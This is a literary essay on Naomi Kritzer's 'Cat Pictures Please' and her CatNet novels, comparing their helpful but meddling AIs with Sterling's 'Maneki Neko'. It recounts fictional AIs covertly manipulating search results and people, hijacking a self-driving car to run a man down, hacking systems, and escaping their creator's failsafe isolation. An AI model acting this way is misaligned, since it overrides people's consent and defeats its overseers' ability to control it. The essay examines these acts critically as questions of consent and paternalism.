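# Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories" and its helpful, meddling AI

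## The collection and its stories about artificial beings

*Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories* is a collection of seventeen science fiction and fantasy stories by the American writer Naomi Kritzer. Fairwood Press, a small publisher in Washington State, published it in July 2017. The narrator of the title story is an artificial intelligence that arose from the systems running a search engine. It likes cat pictures and tries to improve strangers' lives without telling them. A few other stories also feature artificial beings, but those beings have makers or owners who want something from them. The two most relevant to the title story are "Artifice", about a household robot, and "The Golem", about a clay woman in wartime Prague.

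Kritzer, who lives in Saint Paul, Minnesota, published her first story in 1999 and five fantasy novels between 2002 and 2006. Her short fiction has since won four Hugo Awards, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Kritzer, Naomi* calls her short work "genial but subtly sharp-tongued" and says it often deals with how to stay human in a changing world.

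### The book and its title story

The best-supported publication date for *Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories* is 11 July 2017, which appears in both the shop listing from Book & Mortar and the library catalogue Open Library. The publisher, Fairwood Press, gives July 2017 without a day. One online bibliography gives April, but Publishers Weekly, which reviews books ahead of release, still listed the book for July in its 29 May review.

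On her website, Kritzer describes the collection as most of her short fiction from 2011 to 2015, except for a series about seasteads (settlements at sea) that she later combined into the novel *Liberty's Daughter*. Ten of the seventeen stories come from those years. Five are older stories that she had already collected in two e-books in 2011. The other two, "Ace of Spades" and "Perfection", were new.

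Most of the book is not about AI. "What Happened at Blessing Creek" is about a girl with second sight whose parents want to settle on Osage land in an Old West full of dragons. In "The Good Son", one of the Irish fair folk follows a mortal woman to Minneapolis. "So Much Cooking" is written as a food blog whose author keeps posting recipes through a pandemic while her house fills with other people's children. In April 2020, Kritzer wrote an essay for Tor.com about watching that story come true. Cat Eldridge, the publisher of Green Man Review, bought the collection for the title story alone, after fans discussing AI on the website File 770 recommended it, but Eldridge's review, *Naomi Kritzer's Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories*, praises the decency of all the stories.

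"Cat Pictures Please" first appeared in January 2015, in the hundredth issue of the online magazine *Clarkesworld*. In 2016 it won the Hugo for best short story and the Locus Award, which readers of *Locus* magazine vote on. It was also a finalist for the Nebula, which professional science fiction writers award. A Chinese translation by Geng Hui came out in March 2016. The Worlds Without End database entry *Cat Pictures Please* lists four anthologies that reprinted the story, including competing best-of-the-year volumes from Rich Horton and from Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*. Many likely buyers had therefore already read the story by the time Fairwood published the collection, and anyone else could read it free online.

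Publishers Weekly gave *Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories* a starred review, called it "flawless", and recommended it to readers who like the fantastic to stay in the background, with human and robotic feelings in front. That description fits "Artifice" well, but is less accurate for "The Golem", where the heroine's view of the future shapes nearly every scene. The book came seventh among collections in the 2018 Locus Awards.

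### "Artifice"

Robots appear in at least two of the stories. In "Ace of Spades," an American journalist with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, is in China during a war in which American robots called Peacekeepers are fighting. Eldridge warns that neither the situation nor the journalist is what it seems. "Artifice" has a smaller setting, with just a group of friends and a table.

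It first ran in the September 2014 issue of *Analog*, four months before "Cat Pictures Please", and is set in a future where robots do most of the work. Most people live on a stipend and spend their time making art and playing games, as the reader-reviewer J-Sun explains in *Analog, September 2014*. Izzy, the narrator, belongs to a circle that still plays board games in person, although full-immersion virtual reality is available. Her friend Mandy has just broken up with a boyfriend, who took the housekeeping robot with him. Mandy has to replace the robot anyway and has some extra money from her art, so she buys a model that looks human and decides that it can replace the boyfriend too. Izzy's reaction, which Tilton (2014) quotes in *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, mid-June*, is that a standard housekeeper and a really nice vibrator would have been cheaper.

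Mandy calls the robot Joe. She takes him to game night and demands that the others let him play, which annoys them at first. One of the games is Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then keep or break them. The reader-reviewer tpietila points out in *A review by tpietila* that Diplomacy suits the story because a computer brain gives Joe no unfair advantage. He might beat everyone in a game of pure calculation, but in Diplomacy he has to talk to the other players, and they have to decide whether they trust him. The game therefore also gives them practice in treating him as company.

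Things go less well at home. According to West, in *Analog — September 2014*, Mandy enjoys having a compliant partner until his perfection bores her, and then she starts to see him as a project. J-Sun describes the boyfriend before Joe as her latest failed attempt to fix a man. She tweaks Joe, but no amount of tweaking makes him a substitute for a real partner.

Mandy finds Joe too good, and when she tries to make him less so, his flaws are still ones she chose. If she liked her earlier boyfriends partly because she could work on improving them, she needed men who had a character before she met them and who could resist. Mandy also doesn't have to settle whether Joe wants anything for himself before she changes him, because she bought him.

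Her friends have grown to like having Joe at the table. J-Sun thought the story turned out to be more about the robot and the nicer members of the group than about the owner. The story seems to be moving because Joe's owner keeps trying to change him, while the people who value him as he is have no claim on him.

Readers liked the situation in "Artifice" more than the way Kritzer resolves it. Tilton found the story "surprisingly moving", though she complained that Izzy keeps explaining facts about her society that anyone she could be addressing would know. West thought the ending fell flat, and tpietila thought it illogical. Neil Clarke picked the story for his anthology *More Human than Human*, which came out in November 2017, a few months after Kritzer's own book. In reviews of the anthology, Publishers Weekly lists "Artifice" among the humorous stories, while Kirkus Reviews calls it touching.

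Like the AI of the title story, Mandy sees things to fix in someone else's life. Her case is a warning about motive, since she is after her own satisfaction and Joe has no say. The search-engine AI is at least trying to do people some good, but it too intervenes in their lives without their consent.

### "The Golem"

Kirkus Reviews asked of Clarke's androids, "Our needs create these beings, but what are their needs?" "Artifice" mostly leaves that question aside, but Kritzer had already written a story around it. "The Golem" is one of the oldest pieces in the collection; the bibliographic site Author Wars, in *The Golem*, traces it to the December 2000 issue of *Realms of Fantasy*. The story involves almost no technology. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life to serve and protect his community. Kritzer's golem remembers being the most famous one, which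 belonged to Rabbi Löw of Prague. She remembers saving the Jews from a charge of murder by finding a missing Christian girl alive in a cellar, and that the rabbi destroyed her soon afterwards.

*The Golem*, which is online at Baen, begins on 1 December 1941, when two women wake the golem in Prague's Old Jewish Cemetery. Hanna Lieben, who made her, is Jewish, but Alena Nebeský, who helped, is not, and they share a flat by pretending that Hanna is the maid. As golem-makers always have, they want her to protect the Jews of Prague, but she tells them flatly, "No one can protect the Jews of Prague." She has little of her old strength this time, though she can see how people will die and, to the second, when a patrol will pass.

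She can also see that Hanna will be shot in June, during the reprisals for the assassination of Reinhard Heydrich, the Nazi ruler of the Czech lands. Hanna can unmake the golem at any time by changing the word on her forehead from *emet* (truth) to *met* (death). But if the golem stays useful and gives Hanna no reason to destroy her, she will be free in seven months, when Hanna dies. In the meantime she serves Hanna with her own plans in mind. She carries messages for the Resistance but takes the scenic route, because nobody told her to take the fastest one.

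Hanna has told her to help wherever she sees a chance. On her first day out she meets the Fienbaums, a couple with two small children, struggling with their suitcases towards the assembly point for deportation. She knows where each of them will die. She carries a suitcase and says nothing, because she thinks the truth, if they believed it, would only add to their suffering. Afterwards she realizes that by making this deportation easier she has also helped the Germans, who need the deportations to go quietly. The mother, Shayna, thanks her with a silver cigarette case that has a pearl pendant hidden inside.

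In early spring the golem wanders out of the city and realises after twenty minutes that nobody ordered her to, which means she can disobey. She is celebrating with one of Shayna's cigarettes when a young woman named Dobre Kaufman comes along the road, on her way to be deported. This time the golem speaks, and tells Dobre that she will not survive the war if she reports as ordered. She hands Dobre the pearl and sends her to a forger for Catholic papers. Some hours later the golem finds that she no longer knows how Dobre will die. She checks whether she has changed Hanna's fate too, and is relieved to find that she hasn't.

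The missing page matters a good deal to the story's argument. Until then, the golem has used her foresight as an excuse, because if everything is settled, she owes nobody more than help with the luggage. Dobre's case shows that she foresees only what will happen if she doesn't intervene. It also makes her silence with the Fienbaums look worse in hindsight. They might not have believed her, and a family with a baby is harder to hide than one blonde woman travelling alone. But she decided for them that the truth was useless, and she was at least partly wrong.

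On 14 June the reprisals reach the flat. Alena goes out to buy false papers for a friend on the run. She has money for two sets, and she gives the second to the golem instead of keeping it, because she would "rather die with her than lose her" if it meant leaving Hanna. The forger will give Alena's name to the police that same day, and they will knock at 4:17 p.m. The golem takes her papers and goes to sit by Rabbi Löw's grave. If she stays there, she will have everything she has waited for in an hour or two. But at 3:10 she is back at the flat, telling the women to leave at once and giving them the address of a safe apartment in another town. She trades her new papers for Alena's old ones. As the women go down the stairs, their future vanishes from her mind. Then she lights the last cigarette and waits in Alena's place for the police, who can't stop her with bullets but could with a hot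 enough fire.

The golem spends most of the story waiting for her maker to die rather than trying to save anyone, so Publishers Weekly is too generous in summing it up as a golem who once again tries to save the Jews of Prague. Switzer (2024), in *Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories*, comes closer by suggesting that the story is about working out what you can and can't do and then doing your best, but this leaves out how the golem reaches her decision. At the graveside, she is moved by the look on Alena's face when Alena spoke of Hanna, and by the fact that Alena bought papers for her and went without them herself. She isn't obeying a command, since she has known for months that she can ignore commands. Nor is she acting on the purpose Hanna gave her, because protecting a whole people is still impossible. If she owes the two women anything, it is because of how they have treated her, not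 because Hanna made her.

Eldridge rightly compares the golem to the search-engine AI that likes cat pictures, since each starts changing things for people. But the golem lets the person she saves choose whether to act on her warning, and the AI rarely gives anyone that choice. The golem keeps plenty of secrets, including what she is, and she lies to her makers about her night away. Yet when she finally steps in to save someone, she tells that person what is coming and what to do about it. Dobre could have kept the pearl and walked on to the assembly point.

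## How the AI in "Cat Pictures Please" tries to help people

The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" is a search engine that has a mind, though nobody intended it to. It has no name, and unlike the golem, which could carry a suitcase or press a pearl into someone's hand, it has no hands. It tells its own story, addressing its users as "you".

Kritzer started from the old line that the internet loves cat pictures. As she explained in MPR News' *St. Paul author takes home the highest award in sci-fi* (2016), she wondered what would follow if the line were literally true, since the internet would have to be conscious to love anything. The resulting AI has a harmless love of cat pictures, but the plot comes from its desire to help people.

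### What the AI knows and what it wants

The AI says, "I probably know you better than you know yourself," in a passage that Steffen quotes at length in *Hugo Short Story Review*. It knows where its users live, work and shop, what they eat, what arouses them and what frightens them. It probably knows the colour of their underwear and the brand of their refrigerator, and with some phones it may know exactly where they are standing. It also knows things that people keep from one another.

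That claim goes far beyond knowing what refrigerator someone owns. Most of the list covers what people do and own, and someone could know all of it without knowing why a person stays in a bad job or what she would regret. The AI says "probably" but then acts as though the claim were true.

Steffen highlights the story's point that ordinary software can find what people search for, but it takes an AI to find what they need. Suppose a man looks up remedies for tiredness every night at 3 a.m. A search engine would list remedies. An AI that has also seen his work emails and bank balance might decide that he needs a different job, which he never asked about. Once the AI acts on that conclusion, it moves from service to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good.

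The AI's wish for cat pictures is much easier to satisfy, because people post them all day without being asked. It would keep getting them if it left everyone alone, so unlike Mandy in "Artifice", it gains nothing for itself by meddling.

### Looking for a rule of conduct

The AI has calculated that most fictional AIs are evil, and it doesn't want to be. That doesn't tell it what it should do, so it looks for a moral code. It tries religious codes first and finds, as Steffen says, that there are many and that they differ.

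Religious codes also suit the AI badly because they address creatures with bodies, families and neighbours, and much of their content is about food, sex, property and violence. A search engine can easily keep a commandment against adultery or coveting a neighbour's ox, but such a commandment doesn't help it decide which results to put at the top of a page.

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics look more promising, since he invented them for artificial minds. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Kritzer came close to the first law when she summarized the plot for MPR News, saying that the AI "decides to take steps to keep humans from coming to harm." She added, "But it's not a robot.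 It doesn't have a body."

Asimov's robots are usually in a room with the people they have to protect, so the ban on inaction covers only a few humans and immediate physical dangers. The search-engine AI can see the troubles of everyone who uses it. If it took the ban literally, it could never stop intervening, and it can't physically pull anyone out of danger. The second law, which requires robots to obey orders, is hardly more useful, because people don't know the AI is there and so can't give it orders. The closest they come is typing a search, and the AI wants to look beyond what they search for.

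### Help without hands

"All it can do is try to manipulate people — and so it does," Kritzer told MPR News. Manipulation usually means influencing people in ways that bypass their own judgement, often by hiding the influence. Steffen uses a gentler word for the same conduct, writing that the AI puts some search results ahead of others to give a person the "nudge" they need to choose differently. A nudge, in this sense, changes what someone sees or is offered to make one choice more likely, without forcing it.

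The AI decides what would improve a person's life, then moves a useful page up the search results, places an advertisement where the person will see it, or arranges a coincidence so that they come across the right thing at the right time. The person is free to scroll past, which makes this a nudge. But they assume the search engine is ordering results as usual, so they have no reason to ask who wants them to click. Steffen calls the changes undetectable, and adds that real search engines don't give a neutral view of the web either, since an algorithm always decides what comes first. The AI only had to start using this existing machinery with particular people in mind.

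In the story, the AI tries its method on three people. Weeks, in *Clarkesworld #100, January 2015*, thinks the three attempts aptly show what such a mission would require, and they show that helping is much harder than the AI had expected. One reason is that people ignore good advice, and an advertisement for exactly what they need still looks like an advertisement. The AI can repeatedly show someone the right page, but it can't make them read it or call to ask why they haven't, as a friend would.

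The AI also misreads people, and its secrecy makes those mistakes hard to correct. If a friend tells you to leave your job, you can answer that the job isn't the problem. The AI never asks, so when someone doesn't click, it has to guess whether its diagnosis was wrong, the diagnosis was right but the person wasn't ready, or the person didn't notice.

### The network in "Maneki Neko"

Kritzer's story owes a good deal to "Maneki Neko," an earlier story about a helpful network by the American writer Bruce Sterling. Sterling wrote it for a Japanese magazine, and *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* published it in English. The full text is now online at *Lightspeed*. "Maneki neko" is the Japanese name for the ceramic cat that beckons good luck with a raised paw.

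Tsuyoshi Shimizu restores old videotapes in the small Tokyo flat he shares with his pregnant wife. He passes historically interesting footage to the network's machines, which never pay but always return a favour. Strangers send the couple strawberries, homemade pickles, and baby clothes from Australia in his wife's favourite yellow. In return, Tsuyoshi does what his pocket computer tells him. He is buying an iced mocha when it rings and says, "Get one to go." Outside his building he sees an unshaven man in a slept-in suit, guesses that the second cup is for him, and hands over what turns out to be the man's favourite kind of coffee.

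The network also found Tsuyoshi his wife. He was in a video shop when his computer urged him to go up to a woman who had just bought some old cartoons and talk to her about Felix the Cat. He would have been too shy to do it by himself, and he has been grateful ever since. Sterling doesn't mention whether the network prompted her too.

This is the kind of good that Kritzer's AI would like to do, but Sterling's network can do it far more easily. Its members know that it exists, carry its device and greet each other with a cat's-paw hand signal. When it wants a man to have a coffee, it asks someone to take him one. Its members can also tell it when it is wrong, whereas Kritzer's AI can make a mistake about a person and never find out. While Tsuyoshi is having his hair cut at a hotel, the network's computer orders him to the ladies' room on the fourth floor. He explains that it has mixed him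 up with his wife, who has passed her errand on to him. The computer says "Recalibrating" and hangs up.

But Tsuyoshi has agreed to much less than he thinks. His errand at the hotel is to deliver one of the ceramic cats. As instructed, he buys a bottle of bay rum aftershave and gives it to a tourist from New Zealand, who follows his own instructions and pours it into a ventilation grate. Tsuyoshi then slips the cat into a stranger's flight bag. Each step is small, and neither man asks what it is for. The bag belongs to Louise Hashimoto, an American prosecutor whose bodyguard is violently allergic to bay rum.

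Hashimoto once arrested a software pirate and seized his server, along with the AI search engines on it. The network has punished her ever since. Her letters get lost, car alarms go off as she walks past, there is always gum on her chair, and the free pizzas she gets are never the kind she likes. When she landed in Japan, thousands of emailed cat pictures knocked out her pocket computer. She can't prove any of this in court. She says the thing pursuing her has "a million arms and legs", all of which are people.

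Tsuyoshi tells her that he never does anyone any harm, and he seems to mean it, although she has already told him about the allergy. He had no idea when he bought the aftershave that it would disable her bodyguard. The network bypasses his judgement as thoroughly as Kritzer's AI bypasses its users', though he knows perfectly well who is giving the instructions. He agreed to run errands, but nobody told him their combined purpose. The coffee was probably a kindness, but he would have carried it just as cheerfully if it hadn't been.

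Sterling declines to say whether the network is a good thing. In the *Lightspeed* *Author Spotlight* interview that accompanied the reprint, he calls the story "a detailed speculation on how it might look and feel" and denies that it is a moral sermon. He also attributes fear of powerful networks mostly to people projecting their own anxieties, but Hashimoto, whose toilets have stopped flushing, has some real cause for fear.

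The ending supports both views of the network. Tsuyoshi's brother is an exhausted manager who complained on the phone the night before that he couldn't find the right girl. He appears at the hotel window on a window-washers' platform, offers to take Hashimoto to a monastery with no computers or phones, and tells her, "We have everything in common." Sterling has used nearly the same words about Tsuyoshi and his wife. The network may be driving out an enemy, making another match, or both. Hashimoto goes, but she isn't choosing very freely, because a crowd is filling the streets below and she thinks it is coming for her. Tsuyoshi is left handcuffed to the bed, waiting patiently for somebody to free him.

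Sterling shows the network only from outside. A white cat with staring eyes appears on a screen and orders Hashimoto to let Tsuyoshi go, but Sterling never establishes whether one mind is behind everything or a great many machines are trading favours. Kritzer's AI tells readers its reasons and methods itself, and readers see the people it helps from outside, through their data. This is a large part of why her AI is so much easier to like, even though its methods are more secretive than the network's.

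### A dating service that takes payment in cat pictures

At the end of the story, the AI offers a matchmaking service in exchange for cat pictures. This repeats the episode with the video shop and Felix the Cat, except that this time people have to ask to be matched.

Matchmaking fixes some of the earlier problems. People who ignore an advertisement for something they need may listen to a matchmaker, because they have already decided that they want a match. The AI no longer has to guess whether its help is welcome, at least in this area, and people who would rather meet someone another way don't have to take part. If it introduces two people who dislike each other, they can tell it.

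The payment adds the other half of Sterling's system, the returned favour. Until now the AI has helped people without their knowledge, so nobody could thank it, refuse the help or feel that they had done their share. A cat picture takes the customer almost no effort, and the AI could find plenty elsewhere, but sending one makes the customer a party to a bargain. Sterling's cat pictures arrive by the thousand as a punishment, while Kritzer's are a fee that a person can decline to pay.

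The offer also ends some of the secrecy, because the AI makes it while confessing. Readers who believe the narrator know who is running the service, what it has read about them and what it has been doing to other people's search results, which is more than Tsuyoshi ever learns about his network.

The consent is still narrow. Customers agree to be introduced to someone, but not to the years of watching that make the introductions good, and the AI had all that information before it asked them for anything. The agreement also doesn't cover the people the AI has already tried to help, who never learned that anyone was trying. And the AI can still rearrange a customer's search results on another subject if it decides that they need a new job as well.

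## The AI in the CatNet novels and in Kritzer's later stories

At the end of "Cat Pictures Please", the AI has only just begun to ask people whether they want its help. In Kritzer's later work, AIs like it have friends, a maker, a rival and, in one case, users who sign up. The earliest follow-up, "Prophet of the Roads", came out in July 2018 in the anthology *Infinity's End*. Kritzer lists it on her website as possibly a very far-future sequel, "if you squint." The main successor is *Catfishing on CatNet*, a young adult novel that Tor Teen published in November 2019. It was her first novel in thirteen years.

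Kritzer told Locus in *Naomi Kritzer* (2020) that she wanted the setting to have a "just-barely-over-the-horizon feeling". Self-driving cars share the roads with ordinary ones, drones deliver parcels, and a robot teaches sex education.

### An AI that wants to be known

The AI narrates the opening chapter of *Catfishing on CatNet*. Its two favourite things are helping people and looking at cat pictures, and it again tells "you" how much it knows about you, down to your embarrassing collection of patterned duct tape. It used to rely on email, texts and social media, but now it can also watch through baby monitors and listen through voice assistants. It once spent a week analysing data from washing machines and learned that people ignore clothing care labels.

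The new narrator is less sure of itself than the search-engine AI, which thought it probably knew people better than they knew themselves. "I do not entirely understand people," it admits, and it points out that having access to a fact doesn't always mean understanding it. The chapter ends with "Sometimes I wish somebody knew me," a wish that doesn't appear in the short story.

The search-engine AI could get its cat pictures without anyone knowing it existed, but an AI that wants to be known can't get what it wants while hiding. Such an AI also has more to gain from helping people, since they might become its friends.

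CatNet is a website whose members upload animal pictures in exchange for using it. After a while, the moderators put each member into a small chat group, called a Clowder, with people they expect that member to like. Sixteen-year-old Steph Taylor's Clowder is the only group of friends she has ever been able to keep, because she and her mother move every few months to hide from her violent father. One of those friends, CheshireCat, is the AI. Skjam's *Book Review* (2021) explains that the AI is also every moderator on the site. Kirkus Reviews says that the AI runs CatNet partly for the pictures and partly to counter loneliness.

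In the second chapter, CheshireCat asks Steph whether she is worried about starting at a new school, and Steph lies and says she is used to it. The next day Steph asks a moderator named Alice, who is also CheshireCat, to invite Rachel, a girl from her art class. Alice asks how well she knows Rachel and how the new town is. The search-engine AI could not ask anyone such questions. CheshireCat can, but Steph thinks CheshireCat and Alice are different people, and she may tell one of them something she would keep from the other.

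### What goes wrong offline

When Steph complains to her Clowder that a teacher is bullying Rachel, CheshireCat looks into the teacher's internet history. According to the plot summary in TV Tropes' *Catfishing on CatNet*, it finds that she hates teaching, hates Wisconsin, and has a job offer from a friend in Albuquerque that she lacks the nerve to accept. A drone drops a box of self-help books and books about New Mexico on her car, and she takes this as a sign from God and resigns. Arifel (2020) considers CheshireCat the same AI as in the short story and describes the episode in much the same way in *Catfishing on CatNet*. Bliss calls it blackmail in *Catfishing on Catnet*, but neither of the other accounts includes a threat.

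The teacher could have thrown the books away, so this is a nudge. The move may even have been good for her, but if so, that was luck, because CheshireCat was acting for Steph and Rachel, who wanted her gone. The plan also worked partly because she mistook the books for a message from God, which people weigh differently from a stranger's advice.

The next intervention does more damage. The school's robot must follow an abstinence-only curriculum, and it tells students to ask their parents when they raise awkward questions. Steph and her friends hack it so that CheshireCat can give accurate answers. In a passage quoted by a reader on Goodreads' *Catfishing on CatNet*, CheshireCat says it felt "on very solid ethical ground" because studies show that inadequate sex education harms teenagers. It is probably right about the lesson, but the hack puts the school on the national news. Reading the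 End's *Catfishing on CatNet, Naomi Kritzer* (2020) points out that this puts Steph and her mother in sudden danger from her father.

Steph's mother shares the blame. She has warned Steph about her father but refuses to answer most questions about him, so Steph can't judge how dangerous a little publicity might be. She and CheshireCat both withhold information Steph needs while trying to protect her.

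The drone has already made Steph suspicious, and when she confronts CheshireCat, it admits that it is an AI. CheshireCat knows nearly everyone's secrets and had been hoping to tell the Clowder its own, because it believes that people need others to know "the real them". Many of the Clowder's members had already come out to one another. Steph tells Rachel, and later the rest of the Clowder finds out. Helen Power, reviewing the novel on Goodreads, objects that this was CheshireCat's secret to tell. Steph does need help by then, but Power has a point.

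CheshireCat can do far more in the physical world than the search-engine AI could, but it can't always intervene. *The Internet Is Watching You, and It Really Wants to Help* (Cheeseman-Meyer, 2019) recounts how CheshireCat, spying on Steph's father through devices in his home, hears him beating his partner and can do nothing to stop him. According to TV Tropes, police officers hand the fleeing Steph over to her father without asking him to prove who he is. When he tries to kidnap her, CheshireCat takes over a self-driving car and runs him down. It has briefly thought of Asimov's laws, but doesn't know until then whether it is able to harm anyone. It isn't specifically trying to kill him, but it knows he might die and doesn't much mind.

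Annette, the programmer who created CheshireCat, has set up alerts for this kind of event. Her failsafe cuts CheshireCat off from the internet, and she keeps it isolated on a laptop. The Clowder goes to plead with her, arguing that no jury would convict one of them for doing the same thing to save a friend from an armed man. Annette replies that CheshireCat is not legally a person, that the authorities might destroy it, and that she doesn't want to release it if someone else will get hurt. Hermione, one of the Clowder, compares her to Victor Frankenstein, who made a person and then wanted that person dead.

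The jury argument is a good defence of what CheshireCat did to Steph's father, but Annette also has to think about what it might do next, because CheshireCat, unlike an acquitted teenager, can take control of other people's cars. Kritzer never fully answers this worry, since she lets CheshireCat escape through a laptop belonging to Steph's mother. As it escapes, CheshireCat picks up a program that could break the internet's encryption, which Steph's father had wanted for his plan to take over the world.

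Green Man Review's *Naomi Kritzer's Catfishing on CatNet* suggests the proverb about good intentions and the road to hell as a subtitle for the novel. Bliss complains that the AI "trivializes almost all of Steph's obstacles". This is true of the teacher and, for a while, of Steph's father, but he might not have found her without the robot hack. In 2020 the novel won the Lodestar Award, which is given alongside the Hugos for young adult books. Tor Publishing Group's *Catfishing on CatNet* also lists an Edgar Award, for mystery writing, and a Minnesota Book Award.

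### The second AI

*Chaos on CatNet* came out in April 2021. With her father jailed, Steph has settled in Minneapolis, where she makes friends with Nell, who grew up in a sect that expects the end of the world. A fellow student recruits them both to a game on an app that assigns each player personalised tasks. Nell notices that it looks like an app her sect uses, according to the Kirkus review of the novel, and another AI is running both apps.

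TV Tropes gives the fullest account of how it works. The game sends people on errands and pranks, many of which target users of the religious app and feed their fears. That app assigns chores, reinforces piety and recruits new members. To win someone over, the AI has one stranger mention something that nobody could know about them. Later a different stranger picks up the conversation and offers a card for the local group. Other tasks get supplies and weapons to the people who will need them. Most players see only a small errand, as Tsuyoshi did in "Maneki Neko" when he bought the aftershave, but together the errands lead to riots in several cities.

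The new AI began as a stolen copy of CheshireCat's code. A man named Rajiv altered it to carry out his plan to bring down society and build a better one from the ruins. The AI is friendly, believes it is serving the greater good and doesn't know that he has tampered with it. It has been a member of Steph's Clowder under the name Boom Storm.

The two AIs also use such similar methods that someone who saw only their messages and deliveries would have trouble telling which AI had sent them. Steph spots the second AI when an app offers her something too well matched to what she wants, because CheshireCat has helped her in the same way. CheshireCat then looks for the sort of coincidences its own interventions produce and finds a great many.

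Kritzer separates the two AIs mainly by their aims and by how honest they are with Steph. CheshireCat is trying to protect her, and by now she knows that it is an AI. When it sends her a robot dog that it can steer, she knows that CheshireCat controls it. The other AI puts strangers in danger for a plan they have never heard of. It also disables the app CheshireCat uses to talk to Steph, and it impersonates CheshireCat, so for a while she confides in the wrong AI.

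CheshireCat still makes things worse at one point by using an encrypted copy it kept of the code-breaking program to hack more than a hundred gaming sites and send the players contradictory missions. The players and the other AI only speed up. Offering to free the other AI from Rajiv's changes if it calms the riots finally works. The other AI doesn't trust the offer, so Steph volunteers to become its hostage.

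Before that, Steph's mother asks CheshireCat whether it could start a nuclear war. It says it never could, but it can't tell whether its code prevents it or whether that is simply who it is. This answer is uncomfortable because Rajiv's changes turned a copy of the same mind towards violence. The changes also let Kritzer avoid a harder case, in which an unaltered AI thinks carefully about how to help people and decides on riots. Hugo Club (2021), a science fiction blog, admired the book's treatment of algorithms that change behaviour but found the ending "a little too nice and convenient".

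### Minneapolis in 2020

Kritzer's rewrite of *Chaos on CatNet* was due on about 1 June 2020, she told Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, in a 2025 podcast. In late May she was working on a section about rioting in Minneapolis when a police officer, Derek Chauvin, murdered George Floyd there. She missed the deadline. During the unrest that followed, the nearest fires were about a mile from her house, and Uncle Hugo's, a Minneapolis science fiction bookshop that her characters visit, burned down.

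Kritzer's friend Lyda told her to rebuild the bookshop, since the book was set in the future, and to "make the Minneapolis you wanna see." Kritzer put it back and reconsidered how she had written the police. In the finished novel, the officers Steph meets mostly want her to get off the streets or find a warmer coat, although the second AI still manipulates them into arresting her mother. Hugo Club thought the book's plan for better policing was one of its highlights.

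### An app that people choose

The AI in "Better Living Through Algorithms" also gives people small tasks, but these people have signed up for them. The story appeared in *Clarkesworld* in May 2023 and won the 2024 Hugo for best short story. The magazine had recently been in the news for a flood of AI-generated submissions, and Short SF Reviews' *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer* (2023) welcomed a story about a more constructive use for such tools.

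*Better Living Through Algorithms* (Kritzer, 2023) tells its story through Linnea, whose boss pressures his staff to install an app named Abelique. Setting it up takes over an hour. When Linnea ticks goals about productivity, the app wipes her answers and asks her to fill in the form for her own benefit instead. It offers a report for her boss that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee." She then writes that she wants to learn to draw.

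The next morning a volunteer phones to wake her and tells her to open her curtains. When she tries to read Twitter, the app sends her to a forum for artists, then has her draw a dragon before work. Over the next few weeks it plans her meals without raising her grocery bill, gets her onto the bus, and sends her to buy art supplies that cost exactly what she has saved on parking. After two weeks she is making calls too, and reminds one sleepy stranger to go to the dentist.

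When the free month ends, Linnea agrees to let the app round up her payments to the next whole dollar. It keeps small amounts but puts larger ones, such as the 75 cents from a $1.25 purchase, into her own savings account. It also gives money away. Users on Reddit say it paid their bills after they lost their jobs or quit, which it had told some of them to do.

Managers like Abelique while they think it makes people productive, but they call it a security risk once word gets out that it sends people home on time. Linnea admits that the privacy worries are valid, since the app has asked for a video of her closet. Hostile news stories follow, new sign-ups stop, and the app starts steering users to meet in person. Then Linnea's friend Margo, a journalist, finds out that computer scientists at Temple University in Philadelphia are behind it. They had given an AI the goal of making people happy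 and watched what it did.

Nobody shuts Abelique down, and Margo's articles revive interest in it, but people begin using it to sell marketing schemes and meal-replacement shakes. One morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement, and she starts ignoring the app, which sends her fewer requests the less she uses it. Later, an artist she met through Abelique texts to suggest that they paint together. Linnea asks whether the app told her to, and the artist says no, she just misses doing art. They find four other people drawing in the park, and Linnea gives a newcomer one of her brushes.

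Unlike the people in "Cat Pictures Please", Linnea can tell the AI what she wants, see that it is pushing her, and stop listening. Her AI also tracks the results of its help and adjusts, while the search-engine AI had to guess whether its help was working. And it has people to pass on its advice. For example, another user phones with a bedtime reminder, because one on a screen is easy to ignore.

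But Linnea's consent is weaker than it looks. She installs the app under pressure from her boss, grants permissions without much thought and agrees to pay before she knows who runs it. For most of the story she doesn't know she is in an experiment. A former graduate student on the project says the researchers only asked which of two good things made people happier. That is reassuring about what they tried but doesn't explain why they couldn't have told people first.

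Abelique can also be stubborn. It twice tries to get Linnea to buy watercolours, but she buys coloured pencils instead. Another user then brings her a set of watercolours at a meeting. She enjoys them, so the app may have understood her better than she understood herself, but it treated her refusals as a reason to try another route. Doris V. Sutherland, in Women Write About Comics' *How Naomi Kritzer's Science Fiction Strips Away Cyberspace*, says the big twist is "the lack of a twist". The app has no sinister purpose, though its makers had something to hide.

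### Why Kritzer writes hopeful futures

Kritzer likes imagining "at least somewhat brighter futures", as she told Strange Horizons. She thinks that cautionary tales have their place but that a depressing number of people miss the point of them. Her example was a well-known joke in which Meta proudly launches the Torment Nexus from the novel *Please Don't Build the Torment Nexus*. She would rather show people something they could achieve. The book about nuclear war she remembers best from her youth is David Brin's *The Postman*, in which survivors start working together again by restoring the mail.

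Hopeful stories can be misread too. A company could take "Cat Pictures Please" as an argument for watching its customers more closely, because the narrator is likeable and means well. "Better Living Through Algorithms" is harder to misread this way because its happiest scene takes place after everyone has stopped using the app.

The closest Kritzer came to discussing present-day AI in the interview was self-driving cars, which she had expected to be common by then and called "not really very safe." She didn't discuss chatbots or the companies that make them. Her latest book, *Obstetrix*, is about a different subject. According to Legerski (2026), in *Book Stuff*, Kritzer began thinking about it in 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and she wondered what states would do if they lost all their obstetricians.

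## Objections to the AI's secret help, and the replies

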